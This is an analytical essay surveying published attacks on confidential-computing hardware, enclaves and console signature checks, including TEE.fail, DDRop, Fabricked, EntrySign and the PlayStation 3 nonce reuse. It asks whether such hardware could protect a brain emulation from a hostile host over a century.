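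FIPS 140-3, the United States government's current standard for devices and programs that handle cryptographic keys, defines four levels of physical protection. Level 1 requires only ordinary production-quality parts. Level 2 adds features that reveal tampering, such as seals or an opaque coating. A level 3 device has a strong enclosure and erases its unprotected secrets if somebody opens a cover or door. A level 4 device is surrounded by a sensing layer that triggers erasure if anything penetrates it. The device must also cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers use to cause errors.

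Level 4 seems suitable for protecting a mind, but erasing the key in response to tampering would kill a mind that has no other copy. The self-destructing devices of Gennaro and colleagues have the same problem. Level 4 devices also tend to be small modules, whereas a human-scale emulation would probably need thousands of hot processors connected by cables. It would be a much larger engineering project to build an enclosure that detects intrusion from every side and still lets heat escape.

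Ordinary server processors have no such enclosure. In November 2026 AMD announced some specialised chips with a partial equivalent. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, a second piece of silicon covers the back of the chip, monitors for physical attacks, and stops the chip from starting if someone removes the cover. AMD warns that this protection is not tamper-proof. The chips are meant for uses such as defence systems and network equipment, and samples are due in the second half of 2027.

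### The IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 was a plug-in card that banks used from the late 1990s to protect customers' PINs and the cryptographic keys used with them. It was the first device to reach level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the standard then in force. A mesh of fine conductors set in resin surrounded its processor and memory, and other sensors detected X-rays, extreme temperatures and unusual voltages. The card erased its keys if the mesh or any other sensor triggered an alarm.

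In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from the card without disturbing the enclosure. They used commands that the card's banking software permitted, in a combination its designers had not foreseen. The card exported its strong keys under the protection of a much weaker one, which they could find by trial and error. They needed about 20 minutes with the card, one bank employee's permission to combine parts of keys, a $995 circuit board and roughly two days of computing. IBM repaired the software the following year.

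The enclosure worked as intended, but the program it protected had a flaw. An emulator on equally good hardware could fail in the same way, and it would probably accept far more commands than a bank's card. A level 4 certificate for the enclosure is no evidence that the emulator will reject a harmful request.

### Attacks that need only software

Cloud companies usually run each customer's programs in a virtual machine, a complete computer imitated in software, and many virtual machines share one server. The host controls the hypervisor, the program that runs them all. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP extend the idea of an enclave to a whole virtual machine by encrypting its memory and keeping the hypervisor out. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this arrangement separates the party running the chip from the party securing it and the party controlling the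 data. An emulation on rented computers would probably run in one of these protected virtual machines.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack that requires control of the hypervisor but no physical access or special equipment. Many processors run two streams of instructions on each core at once. On AMD processors, a host using one stream could make a protected machine using the other jump to the wrong part of its program or work with the wrong value. This broke the guarantee of integrity, which is that nobody outside can alter what the protected program does.

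Zhang and colleagues used the disturbance to log in without a password, gain administrator rights, run their own code in the core of the operating system, and recover a secret key from a single faulty signature. They never decrypted the machine's memory directly, but someone who could do this to the machine running an emulator could then read the mind. All eight processors they tested had the underlying fault. The processors covered every generation of AMD's Zen design from the first to the fifth, although only two of them supported protected virtual machines.

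The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and released patches in July and October 2025, before the details became public. Operators who could not install the patches could turn off the second stream. AMD said that an attacker with administrator privileges could exploit the flaw. This condition makes the flaw less alarming to most customers, but a hostile host running an emulation would already have those privileges.

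Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April 2026, broke more of the protection (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026). It requires control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware, both of which AMD's design treats as untrusted. During the attack, the processor reported that protection was active although it had not properly set up the table that keeps the host out. The researchers could then read and change a protected machine's memory after the machine had passed attestation. Gaining this access took about two attempts on average and 1.59 milliseconds, and the victim could not detect the failed attempts.

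Schlüter and colleagues also made an altered machine pass attestation as the genuine one every time they tried. A key holder who checked for the hash of emulator version 1 would have received that hash from a machine running something else. They tested only one processor, from the fifth Zen generation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, AMD has issued firmware fixes for the third, fourth and fifth generations.

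Other attacks on SEV-SNP came before and after Fabricked. *RMPocalypse*, from October 2025, also defeated attestation and exposed protected data, with a reported success rate of 100%. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) exploited the same internal connection between parts of the chip as Fabricked, and *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes another attack on that connection, named Staleus. Mior, from November 2026, also lets a host read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports (XCA, *Mior*, 2026).

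Skyfall became public in the same week as Mior. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack lets privileged software recover a protected machine's data from inside the processor, partly by exploiting gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier flaw. Both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the start-up firmware. The researchers demonstrated both in laboratory tests, according to Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*.

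That makes at least seven published attacks on one product in about 13 months, none of which required physical access. The number of published attacks depends partly on how much a vendor lets outsiders see, so this count doesn't show that Intel's equivalent, TDX, is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's processors too but found the relevant mechanism proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD had published much of its code. Google's Project Zero reviewed TDX and found no weakness to malicious firmware, but it also complained about the lack of specifications and source code.

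Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud companies have to learn of such a flaw before their customers do, because the companies install the repair, yet they are also the possible attackers. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, and the public learned of it in April 2026. A host that heard about it early in those eight months could have used it against minds whose friends still trusted the attestation reports.

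### A circuit board on the memory bus

The TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, requires both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) inserted a small board called an interposer between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

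These servers use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise a repeated value. Chuang and colleagues exploited this weakness to extract the secret key that a genuine Intel processor uses to certify what software it is running. Intel's own records listed the machine as fully up to date. With the key, the researchers could sign an attestation report for any program on any computer, even an unprotected one.

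The researchers also extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on a fifth-generation AMD processor. In another test, they ran an interface to a language model with no protection, yet passed NVIDIA's attestation for protected graphics processors by presenting a different computer's report as their own.

One attack targeted Secret, a blockchain system in which all the validating computers share a master key. Extracting one machine's private key was enough to get the network's master key. An emulation spread over thousands of chips that all held the same data key would have the same weakness, because the host could get the key by attacking any one of them.

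In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD ruled out any repair because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) and listed three affected generations of its Xeon server processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also indicated that no update could change the memory encryption in existing processors, and they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

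*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) followed with an attack on freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest data written to it. The attack uses an interposer board that can discard selected writes on their way to memory. The old data stay in place and still decrypt correctly, so the processor uses them as if they were current. The parts cost $159 per board in a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install the board and can do everything else remotely.

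The DDRop attack affects Intel TDX, the server version of Intel's enclaves, and AMD SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers read a victim machine's memory and also made a backdoored machine pass attestation as trusted. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that they demonstrated the memory reading only in TDX's default mode. Forging the attestation also worked in the stricter optional mode. The effect on AMD's product is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, but no simple software patch exists for either product. Both companies replied that the attack falls outside their threat models because it needs physical access.

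### What stale memory would do to an emulation

An emulation replaces its state s(t) with s(t + Δt) at every step. If a host discarded some of those writes, part of the mind would stay at the earlier moment while the rest moved on. A monotonic counter would not reveal this, because the emulator compares the counter with its data only when it loads a saved file, and these stale data are in working memory. The host might prevent a particular memory from forming if it had a detailed map of where the emulator stores everything, but otherwise it would be more likely to injure the mind than to control it.

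Rewinding a whole mind to an earlier state this way would be much harder, because its data would fill thousands of memory modules and the host would need a board on each one. On an Intel machine in its default mode, the host could more easily use DDRop to read out the mind and then rewind the copy on an ordinary computer.

*CacheWarp*, a 2024 attack on SEV-SNP, let a host do a smaller version of this with software alone, returning recently changed data in a protected machine to its previous state. Zhang and colleagues report that microcode updates repaired the flaw in third-generation Zen processors and that the fourth generation includes a fix.

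Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers protected against stale data but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Server designs gave up that protection, and the non-repeating encryption that went with it, to support about a terabyte. A human-scale emulation needs 1,000 to 3,000 times that much, so the reason for leaving out the protection would apply even more strongly. Its programmers could add their own checks by keeping a hash of every region of memory inside the chip, but updating those hashes at each step would slow the mind down.

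### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Attestation can fail even when every chip is sound and every key is still secret. A customer's computer usually checks the protected machine's attestation report while setting up an encrypted connection to it. In a relay attack, the customer's computer checks a genuine machine's report but encrypts data for a malicious one.

In January 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and two colleagues presented a formal analysis of such connections, using a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that the researchers had tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection and that none prevented relaying. The weakness, which is rated high severity, arises because attestation identifies the software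 but not the machine's location. To exploit it, an attacker has to divert the connection to a machine it has compromised. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, a reply from one of the affected companies, lists Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the other vulnerable systems.

Sending the report after the connection is complete may fix the weakness. In a March summary, Sardar (2026) listed no known attacks on designs that do this. A newer proposal for sending the report during set-up still allows relaying, according to the IETF draft *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), because the value that ties the report to the connection contains no shared secret. The draft comes from the researchers who found the weakness.

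If an emulation's key holder used one of the vulnerable designs, the data key could go to the wrong machine during a move. The exchange adapted earlier from Anati and colleagues seems to avoid this, because the key holder encrypts the data key directly to the attested enclave. It does not protect against TEE.fail or Fabricked, because those attacks produce false attestation reports.

### Leaks through side channels

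A side channel leaks information through a by-product of computing, such as timing, power use or the order in which a program reads memory. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that lets a host trace the memory accesses of a protected Intel machine. The researchers asked AMD whether its own products were affected, and AMD replied that all the techniques belong to a known and documented category that it treats as out of scope. Zhang and colleagues note that several side channels on SEV-SNP remain open, though a protected program can defend itself against them in software.

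Schlüter and colleagues cite two earlier laboratory attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used changes in encrypted memory to recover neural-network weights and users' inputs. A company might regard this as theft of its property, but if the AI system has interests, it is also a partial reading of the system's mind.

On these servers, updating every neuron in a fixed order would hide an emulation's pattern of memory accesses, but someone watching the memory bus could still see which parts of the brain were active without decrypting anything. Under deterministic encryption, a neuron's scrambled data would change from one step to the next only if its stored values changed, as they would in an active neuron. The emulator could prevent this leak by mixing a fresh random number into each block before storing it, though this would use more memory and slow the emulation.

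### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel, AMD and Arm responded to an earlier interposer attack, the $50 Battering RAM, by saying that their threat models, which list the attackers a product is supposed to withstand, currently exclude physical attacks (The Hacker News, 2025). Chuang and colleagues explain that the vendors designed these products for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security. Stronger memory encryption would also bring back the limits on memory size that server designs were meant to remove.

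The exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company. The bank mainly fears intruders, other customers and perhaps a dishonest remote administrator, while guards and locked racks deal with physical attackers. But the guards work for the host, so the bank can't rely on them if the host itself is the attacker. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, argued in comments carried by Wombatech (2025) that these attacks should change the mind of anyone who expected private computing in an untrusted data centre.

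DDRop requires brief physical access, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways an attacker might get it. Technicians and contractors already have access to the racks, someone could fit the board before delivery, or a government could compel the operator to let its agents in. A digital mind has reason to fear all of these people. The exclusion of physical attacks also affects which flaws get fixed. AMD patched the software attacks StackWarp and Fabricked but declined to address TEE.fail, a physical attack.

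Applied to an emulation, the attacks would give a hostile host the following:

| Attack | What the host could do to an emulation | What would limit the host |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Obtain the data key, from memory or with a forged report, and run copies anywhere | A key holder who also checks where the machine is |
| StackWarp | Alter the running emulator (writing), then take control of it and read the mind | Updated microcode, or one stream per core |
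| Fabricked and Mior | Read and write the running mind, or obtain the key with a forged report | Repaired firmware, where it exists |
| Skyfall and side channels | Read fragments of the mind's state | Updates for some leaks, a carefully written emulator for others |
| Relay | Receive the data key during a move and run a copy | Encrypting the key directly to the attested enclave |
| DDRop | Hold parts of memory at an earlier state (rewinding); on Intel, also read the mind or forge a report | New memory encryption with freshness checks |

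The differences between the rows matter less than they appear to, because a host that obtains the data key and the encrypted disks can run a copy of the mind on an ordinary computer, where all five kinds of access are available. Neither the original nor its friends would have any sign that the copy exists.

### Cost, detection and patching

Defenders of this hardware can argue that it is useful even if it can be broken, because an attack has to be worth the expense and the risk of being caught, and vendors repair many flaws before criminals learn of them. This argument has some support. When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

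The estimated cost of equipment for a physical attack has fallen from $170,000 to under $1,000, and then to $159 for a more powerful device. Cost is now the weakest part of the argument, made by some operators of protected systems, that such attacks need expensive equipment and carefully controlled laboratories. A mind whose copies could do skilled work for years would be worth far more than $159 to a thief. Developing an attack still takes a lot of expertise. Nine researchers from four institutions built DDRop, but they have released the board designs and firmware, so the next attacker can start from their work.

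Detection works well against intruders but poorly against an attacker who owns the building. Attacks are also leaving fewer technical signs. Earlier interposers for this type of memory had to slow it down, which an observer might notice, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. After reading a machine's memory, the attacker can restore the original data and leave the machine running with its attestation status unchanged. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Even without technical detection, a large hosting company has a reason to behave well, because an employee might reveal an attack and the company could lose all its other customers.

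Patches can fix flaws in microcode and firmware, and a key holder can refuse to send a mind to a machine that lacks the latest ones. But the host installs the patches, so a mind already on a hostile machine may never receive them. Some patches also interrupt service. When three flaws in recent AMD processors were disclosed in November 2026, Google Cloud told affected customers to update their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). An emulation would experience this as a pause at best. Under the strictest protection against rewinding, it would survive only an orderly shutdown.

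Chuang and colleagues describe two measures that some blockchain systems are adopting where no patch is possible. Users can demand evidence that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only processors on a list whose locations they know. Either measure would stop a stranger from attacking a server at home. But both require users to trust the data centre's operator, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

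The defenders' reply is therefore strong when the attacker is a thief, and fairly good when the attacker is a reputable company with many customers. Present server hardware offers little protection against a host that wants one particular mind, or a state that can send agents into the building, if they are willing to open the machine.

### A century of small risks

Most secrets on servers lose their value in time, but an emulation might want protection for a century or more. If the chance of a successful break is p in each year and the years are independent, then

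Pr(no break in n years) = (1 − p)^n

If p, the yearly chance of a break, is 1%, the chance of no break in 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that to 95% would require a p of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Nobody can measure a risk that small for a product only a few years old. The published attacks don't give a value for p either, because finding a flaw in a laboratory is different from using it on a particular victim. But they make one in 2,000 hard to believe for current servers.

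The risk in one year will not really be independent of the risk in the next. A single flaw can expose every machine of one design on the same day, and a better design could lower the risk for decades. Running faster also reduces the risk per subjective year. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain lives through a subjective century in about five weeks, during which a yearly risk of 1% amounts to only 0.1%. But a thief could run a stolen copy just as fast.

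Backups make a person much less likely to be deleted, but they make theft more likely. Suppose someone keeps ten copies with ten unrelated hosts, and each host has an independent 1% chance of being breached each year. The chance that none is breached in a century is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, so at least one copy would almost certainly be stolen.

If an attacker breaks a chip's protection and copies the mind, the vendor can patch the chip and the key holder can move the mind to a better machine, but the attacker still has the copy and can make more.

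Moving the mind to a new chip before the old design fails does not remove the danger either. The old host can keep the old processor and a copy of the encrypted disks. If someone finds a way, 30 years later, to extract that processor's secret, the host can decrypt the mind as it was on the day it left. To prevent this, someone would have to destroy the old processor, which belongs to the host.

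## What the record of signature-checked devices shows

Signed code has been tested longest on games consoles, against people who own the hardware and can take it apart. 3mdeb's conference report *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) contrasts consoles with personal computers. Someone who secures a personal computer can assume they are protecting its owner from outsiders, but a console has to protect its contents even from its owner. An emulation running on a stranger's machine would need the same kind of protection.

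In his 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Tony Chen of Microsoft described how the company secured its Xbox One. He claimed that hackers had run pirated games on every earlier console, although the makers had designed nearly all of them to prevent it. The Xbox One had by then gone almost six years without this happening. Its designers treated anything the console read from its flash memory, its hard drive or even its working memory as untrustworthy. Server vendors, who exclude physical attacks from their threat models, design against a much weaker attacker.

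### How long the devices lasted

*Console Hacking 2010*, by the hackers bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), lists how long various devices lasted before they were hacked. The table gives some of those figures and adds the Xbox One, whose first-stage code was hacked in 2026, after about 12 years, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

| Device | Launched | Time until hackers broke it |
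|---|---|---|
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | about 4 years |
| Xbox One | 2013 | about 12 years |

These times depend on how much hackers wanted to get in as well as on how good the protection was. According to bushing and colleagues, most of the people who broke these devices wanted to run Linux or their own programs, and piracy followed. The PlayStation 3 originally let its owners install Linux. Sony left that option out of a later model and then removed it from the older ones. The hackers count only 12 months from when the console was closed to when it was broken. A machine running one obscure emulation might attract nobody for decades, but thieves might immediately target one running a skilled worker they could copy.

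Chen made the same claim for the PlayStation 4 as for the Xbox One, but Semiconductor Engineering notes that hackers eventually broke into the other consoles of that generation.

### A random number used twice

The PlayStation 3 checked signatures with a standard method called ECDSA. To sign a program, Sony combined the program's hash e with its secret key d and a number k, which has to be random and different for every signature. The result is a pair of numbers, r and s. (This s has nothing to do with an emulation's state variables.) The signer calculates r from k alone, in a way that nobody can practically reverse, and then calculates

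s = (e + d × r) / k

All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed number n, so only the remainder after division by n is kept. Dividing by k means multiplying by the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k.

Take n = 23, a secret key d = 7 and a random number k = 5. Let r be 3, a value chosen for this illustration and not calculated from k. Dividing by 5 is then the same as multiplying by 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 1. Suppose the signer uses k = 5 for two programs whose hashes are 4 and 10:

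s₁ = (4 + 7 × 3) / 5 = 25 / 5 = 5
s₂ = (10 + 7 × 3) / 5 = 31 / 5 = 8 × 14 = 112, which leaves 20

The two signatures are (3, 5) and (3, 20). Anyone can see that r is the same in both, so k must have been the same too. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the secret key and leaves k as the only unknown:

k = (e₁ − e₂) / (s₁ − s₂) = (4 − 10) / (5 − 20) = 6 / 15 = 2 / 5 = 2 × 14 = 28, which leaves 5

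The first signature then gives up the secret key:

d = (s₁ × k − e₁) / r = (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 21 / 3 = 7

The real numbers are much longer, but a computer can do the same calculation almost instantly. Sony had used the same k repeatedly. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported that another hacker published the console's root key four days after the talk. Anyone with that key could sign a program so that the console accepted it as Sony's own.

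Sony reused the same random number when it signed PlayStation 3 programs, so anyone could calculate its private signing key from two signatures. Better tamper resistance in the console would not have helped, because the flaw was in how Sony made the signatures. If an emulation's data key were sealed to a signer who made the same mistake, a host could calculate the signing key from two published updates and sign a program that reads the emulation's memory.

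Other manufacturers have made the same mistake. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA*, a study by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the company CryptoExperts, found a repeated k in about 26% of the more than 313,000 certificates it examined from Cisco security appliances. Anyone who knows one appliance's secret key can rearrange the signing equation to find every k it used, and can then calculate the secret key of any other appliance that used one of those numbers.

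Errors can occur in checking a signature as well as in making one. *Console Hacking 2013* (comex, marcan42 and svenpeter42, 2013) lists "RSA with strncmp" among the best hacks of the Wii. The function strncmp compares pieces of text and stops at the first zero byte, which marks the end of a text. The Wii used it to compare hashes, which are not text. If both hashes began with a zero byte, the console treated them as equal without comparing the rest. A forger could therefore make small changes to a program until its hash began with a zero byte, which takes about 256 attempts on average.

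### A hash that anyone could match

Processors carry out some of their instructions with small internal programs called microcode. AMD can correct the microcode after it has sold a chip, and the chip is supposed to load only corrections that AMD has signed. Researchers at Google found a way around this check and called it EntrySign. According to their explanation, quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), AMD had used a function called CMAC where it needed a hash.

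CMAC divides a file into blocks m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on, and encrypts them in a chain with a secret key K:

cᵢ = E(K, cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ)

Here E is encryption and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Apart from a detail in the final block, the last value of c is the file's fingerprint. Someone without K can't predict it. Someone with K can change the early blocks as they like, calculate the altered value c′ᵢ₋₁, and then choose the next block to cancel the change:

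m′ᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ c′ᵢ₋₁

The input to the next encryption now matches the one in the original file, so the fingerprint is unchanged and AMD's old signature is valid for the new file.

Every processor needed K to do the check, so extracting it from one chip would expose all the chips that shared it. The Google researchers found that K was an example key printed in a United States government standard, and that AMD kept using it until at least the fourth Zen generation. Nspace and spq (2025) state in *EntrySign* that the flaw lets them run their own microcode on all AMD processors from the first Zen generation to the fifth.

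heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* describes Google's demonstration, in which the processor's instruction for producing random numbers always returned 4. If an emulator generated its data key with that instruction alone, the host would know the key in advance. If a signing program took its k from there, it would repeat k and disclose its secret key, as Sony did.

AMD acknowledged that an attacker with administrator privileges could use the flaw to break the confidentiality and integrity of a protected virtual machine. A hostile host could alter the processor instructions beneath the emulator without changing the emulator itself, so the emulator's hash would stay the same. AMD's fix replaced CMAC with a proper hash function, and a protected machine can use attestation to confirm that the host has installed the fix. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification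 Vulnerability* (2025) repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of real attacks.

The repair also shows how hard it is to change a signature check once the hardware is in use. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating-system update is not enough and that the computer's manufacturer has to supply new start-up firmware. A machine without this firmware can't verify the new kind of signature, so it can't load the microcode AMD has issued since, including later repairs.

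### Keys that leaked

Someone who has the signing key can forge signed code without breaking the cryptography. In 2023 extortionists broke into the computer maker MSI and published internal files that included private keys for signing firmware. Some of the keys were for Intel Boot Guard, a feature that checks the first firmware a computer loads. The manufacturer permanently writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into each computer's hardware, so MSI could not replace the leaked keys in machines it had already sold.

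PKfail, a flaw that the security firm Binarly disclosed in 2024, resulted from carelessness. A firmware supplier gave computer makers a sample key for testing, with the words "do not trust" in its name. The makers were supposed to replace it with their own, but they sold hundreds of models with the sample still in place as the highest key in the start-up checks. The private half of the key had leaked, so anyone who found it could approve software for all those models.

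Sony's repair service also leaked. According to bushing and colleagues, Sony fixed one way into the PlayStation 3, but the console had a service mode that a special USB device could switch on. Hackers extracted the keys for this mode and used a leaked Sony program to reinstall the older, vulnerable software. A machine running an emulation might also need a service mode so that technicians could repair faulty chips. Anyone with the service keys could then disable the protection against old versions, and perhaps the counter that prevents rewinding.

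### First-stage code that nobody can replace

In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, which exploits a flaw in the Boot ROM of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could correct the flaw only in new chips. To use the exploit, an attacker has to connect the phone to a computer by cable. On the models with a separate security processor, the flaw alone did not reveal data encrypted under the owner's passcode. Keeping the most valuable keys away from the program that starts the device therefore limited the damage.

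Microsoft planned for mistakes in the Xbox One by making almost every layer replaceable. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, explains that the console's applications, kernel, hypervisor and firmware each have their own protection, and that the keys change with each version, so breaking one version doesn't let an attacker decrypt the next. Only the boot ROM can't be replaced, so Microsoft kept it small, with about 19 kilobytes of executable code.

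Hackers got into some of the console's outer layers. In 2024 the Collateral Damage exploit gave its users control of the virtual machine in which the console's apps run. De Meo, in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, reports that one developer said this was not a jailbreak. Xbox One Research (2024) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app used to get in. It also reports that a separate flaw in a game had let people copy some games from the console. The layered design worked roughly as Microsoft intended, since each break was partial and the company could respond.

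No one broke the Xbox One's boot ROM until 2026, when Markus Gaasedelen attacked it with voltage glitches, very brief drops in the power supply that make a processor skip or garble an instruction. According to an account quoted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026), he had to develop new tools because he could not see what the console was doing. One glitch made the processor skip the step that switches on memory protection. Another disrupted the copying of a file header, so the processor jumped to data he had supplied.

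An article in Semiconductor Engineering that promotes testing for this kind of fault puts the chance of success at about 1% for each glitch, or about one in 10,000 for both. Finding the right timing took millions of trials. Once the timing is known, a host that could make one attempt a second would need less than three hours on average. The attacker takes control before the console checks signatures or derives its keys, and so can also decrypt all the later firmware.

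A flaw like this in an emulation's machine might let the host obtain the seal key by shutting the mind down in the ordinary way and glitching the processor as it restarted. The affected consoles are early Xbox One models, and nobody can patch them. Later models may be stronger, since *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, lists glitch protection as a feature of the Xbox One X.

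The best result in the table, twelve years, is impressive for a mass-market product in the hands of its attackers. It suggests that engineers can build much better protection than present servers have, but it is still far short of a century.

### Approved programs that do harm

Some attackers use old software that has a known flaw but a genuine signature, so they don't need to forge or steal anything. BlackLotus, malware that researchers described in 2023, takes control of a Windows computer before Windows starts by installing an old, flawed copy of Microsoft's bootloader. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, but computers still accepted the old copy because Microsoft had not yet withdrawn its approval. Withdrawing approval can stop older computers and recovery disks from starting, so a signer has good reasons to hesitate.

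In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted a hidden back door into the company's network-monitoring program while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the result, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. The company sent the program out as an ordinary update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

Even careful signers approve more than they intend to. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* describes how a security engineer broke a hypervisor that the engineer considers among the most secure code Microsoft has written. It had only one known software bug before then. Microsoft had signed small programs for the hypervisor to run during updates. The engineer collected about 25 and found that any game could typically run them at any time, on any version of the system. One relied on data in memory that an attacker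 could change.

The author also replaced code that had already passed its signature check. The console encrypted this code in memory but could not detect changes to it. The encryption varied in only 1,024 ways, so the author could try them one by one.

Xbox One Research found that a Microsoft-signed developer tool on the Xbox One would compile and run instructions from a text file. The console accepted the tool because it was signed and did not treat the text file as a program, so people could run any unsigned code they liked. An emulator with a scripting feature would have the same problem, and researchers would probably want such a feature for their experiments.

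The PlayStation 3 had a separate processor core that kept its keys where the rest of the machine could not read them. Hackers who had taken over the operating system could still use that core to decrypt any program, so Bushing and colleagues called the core "pointless". Keeping an emulation's data key inside a chip might likewise give no protection if the chip decrypted the mind for any program that requested it.

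Attackers eventually obtained keys from the protected core through a list that Sony had added to withdraw approval from bad programs. The core copied the list into its own memory, using the length stated in the list. A list with a false length overwrote the core's code and let the attackers run programs Sony had not approved.

In all these cases the signatures were valid, but a signature shows only who approved a program, not what the program will do to the data it opens. A games company can ban a bad program the next week and lose only some sales. The limitation matters more for a mind, because withdrawing approval from a program doesn't undo any copying or alteration it has already done.

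AI tools have made it faster to search approved programs for flaws. Microsoft reported in March 2025 that its researchers had used Security Copilot, an AI assistant it sells, to help find 20 vulnerabilities in three open-source bootloaders. One of them, GRUB2, starts many Linux computers that check signatures. Microsoft's staff directed the search and confirmed the results, so the report is evidence that AI can speed up experts' work, not that it could find the flaws alone, though models have improved since then.

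Faster searching for flaws helps defenders if they can search a program before they sign it or repair it afterwards, but it helps only attackers if the flaw is in a boot ROM already in use, or in an old emulator that can still open last year's disks. Someone designing protection for a digital mind should probably assume that every flaw in its first-stage code will be found during the mind's lifetime.

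### When certificates expire

Signatures also need upkeep when nobody is attacking. Most personal computers that use Secure Boot, the PC version of the chain of signature checks, rely on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. These expire between June and October 2026, and Microsoft has had to distribute replacements to a very large number of machines from many manufacturers. A computer that misses the replacement still starts, but it can no longer receive new security fixes for the earliest stages of startup.

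Microsoft lets programs with old signatures keep running after the certificate expires. If a machine instead blocked them from that date, an emulation running on it would stop on a day fixed 15 years earlier unless someone had renewed the certificate. Microsoft's rule is clearly better for a mind that has no other copy. But it also leaves an old bootloader with a known flaw acceptable until someone specifically bans it, which BlackLotus exploited.

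If each certificate lasts 15 years, a century of protection would need six renewals. Each time, someone must have the authority to issue the new certificate, and the machine must receive it. The original company may no longer exist by the third or fourth renewal. An emulation could reduce this dependence by sealing its data key to an exact program, but it would still need someone to renew the certificates for the underlying firmware.

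### Proof of behaviour in place of a signature

Hardware could require evidence about the program itself. Edward Yang's *How to build DRM you can trust* (2012, written as ezyang) proposed a processor that runs a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof. Yang was thinking of copy protection, cars and 3D printers, and noted that the technology was not ready for industry.

The processor would contain a proof verifier and a set of theorems that state what a program must or must not do. The verifier checks that each step of a program's proof follows from the steps before it. Finding a proof may take experts a long time, but checking it is mechanical. Once the check succeeds, the program runs directly, without the proof. The theorems would be public, and anyone could write a program that satisfied them.

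The data key could be made available to any program proven to satisfy a given theorem. A repaired emulator could then open the mind without anyone's approval. A program built to read out the mind's memory could not, because the claim that it satisfies the theorem would be false and so have no valid proof. This would avoid the choice in sealed storage between shutting out repairs and trusting the signer.

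Whether this would protect a mind depends on what the theorem can express. Privacy is the easiest case. Let x be a mind's internal state and u its inputs. Let Out be the messages the mind chooses to send, and let Obs be everything the host can observe. The theorem would require, for any two states x and x′ and any inputs u, that

if Out(x, u) = Out(x′, u), then Obs(x, u) = Obs(x′, u)

Under this rule, the host learns nothing about the mind beyond what the mind tells it. Yang expected this kind of rule to be feasible for secret keys but warned that timing can leak data slowly. The definition of Obs would have to include timing, memory addresses and power use, and a program could exploit anything left out.

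Freedom from editing can also be stated as a theorem. The theorem would require the emulator to apply the update rules F at every step and change the mind's data in no other way. A program that made its mind more loyal would not meet this requirement unless F already included that change.

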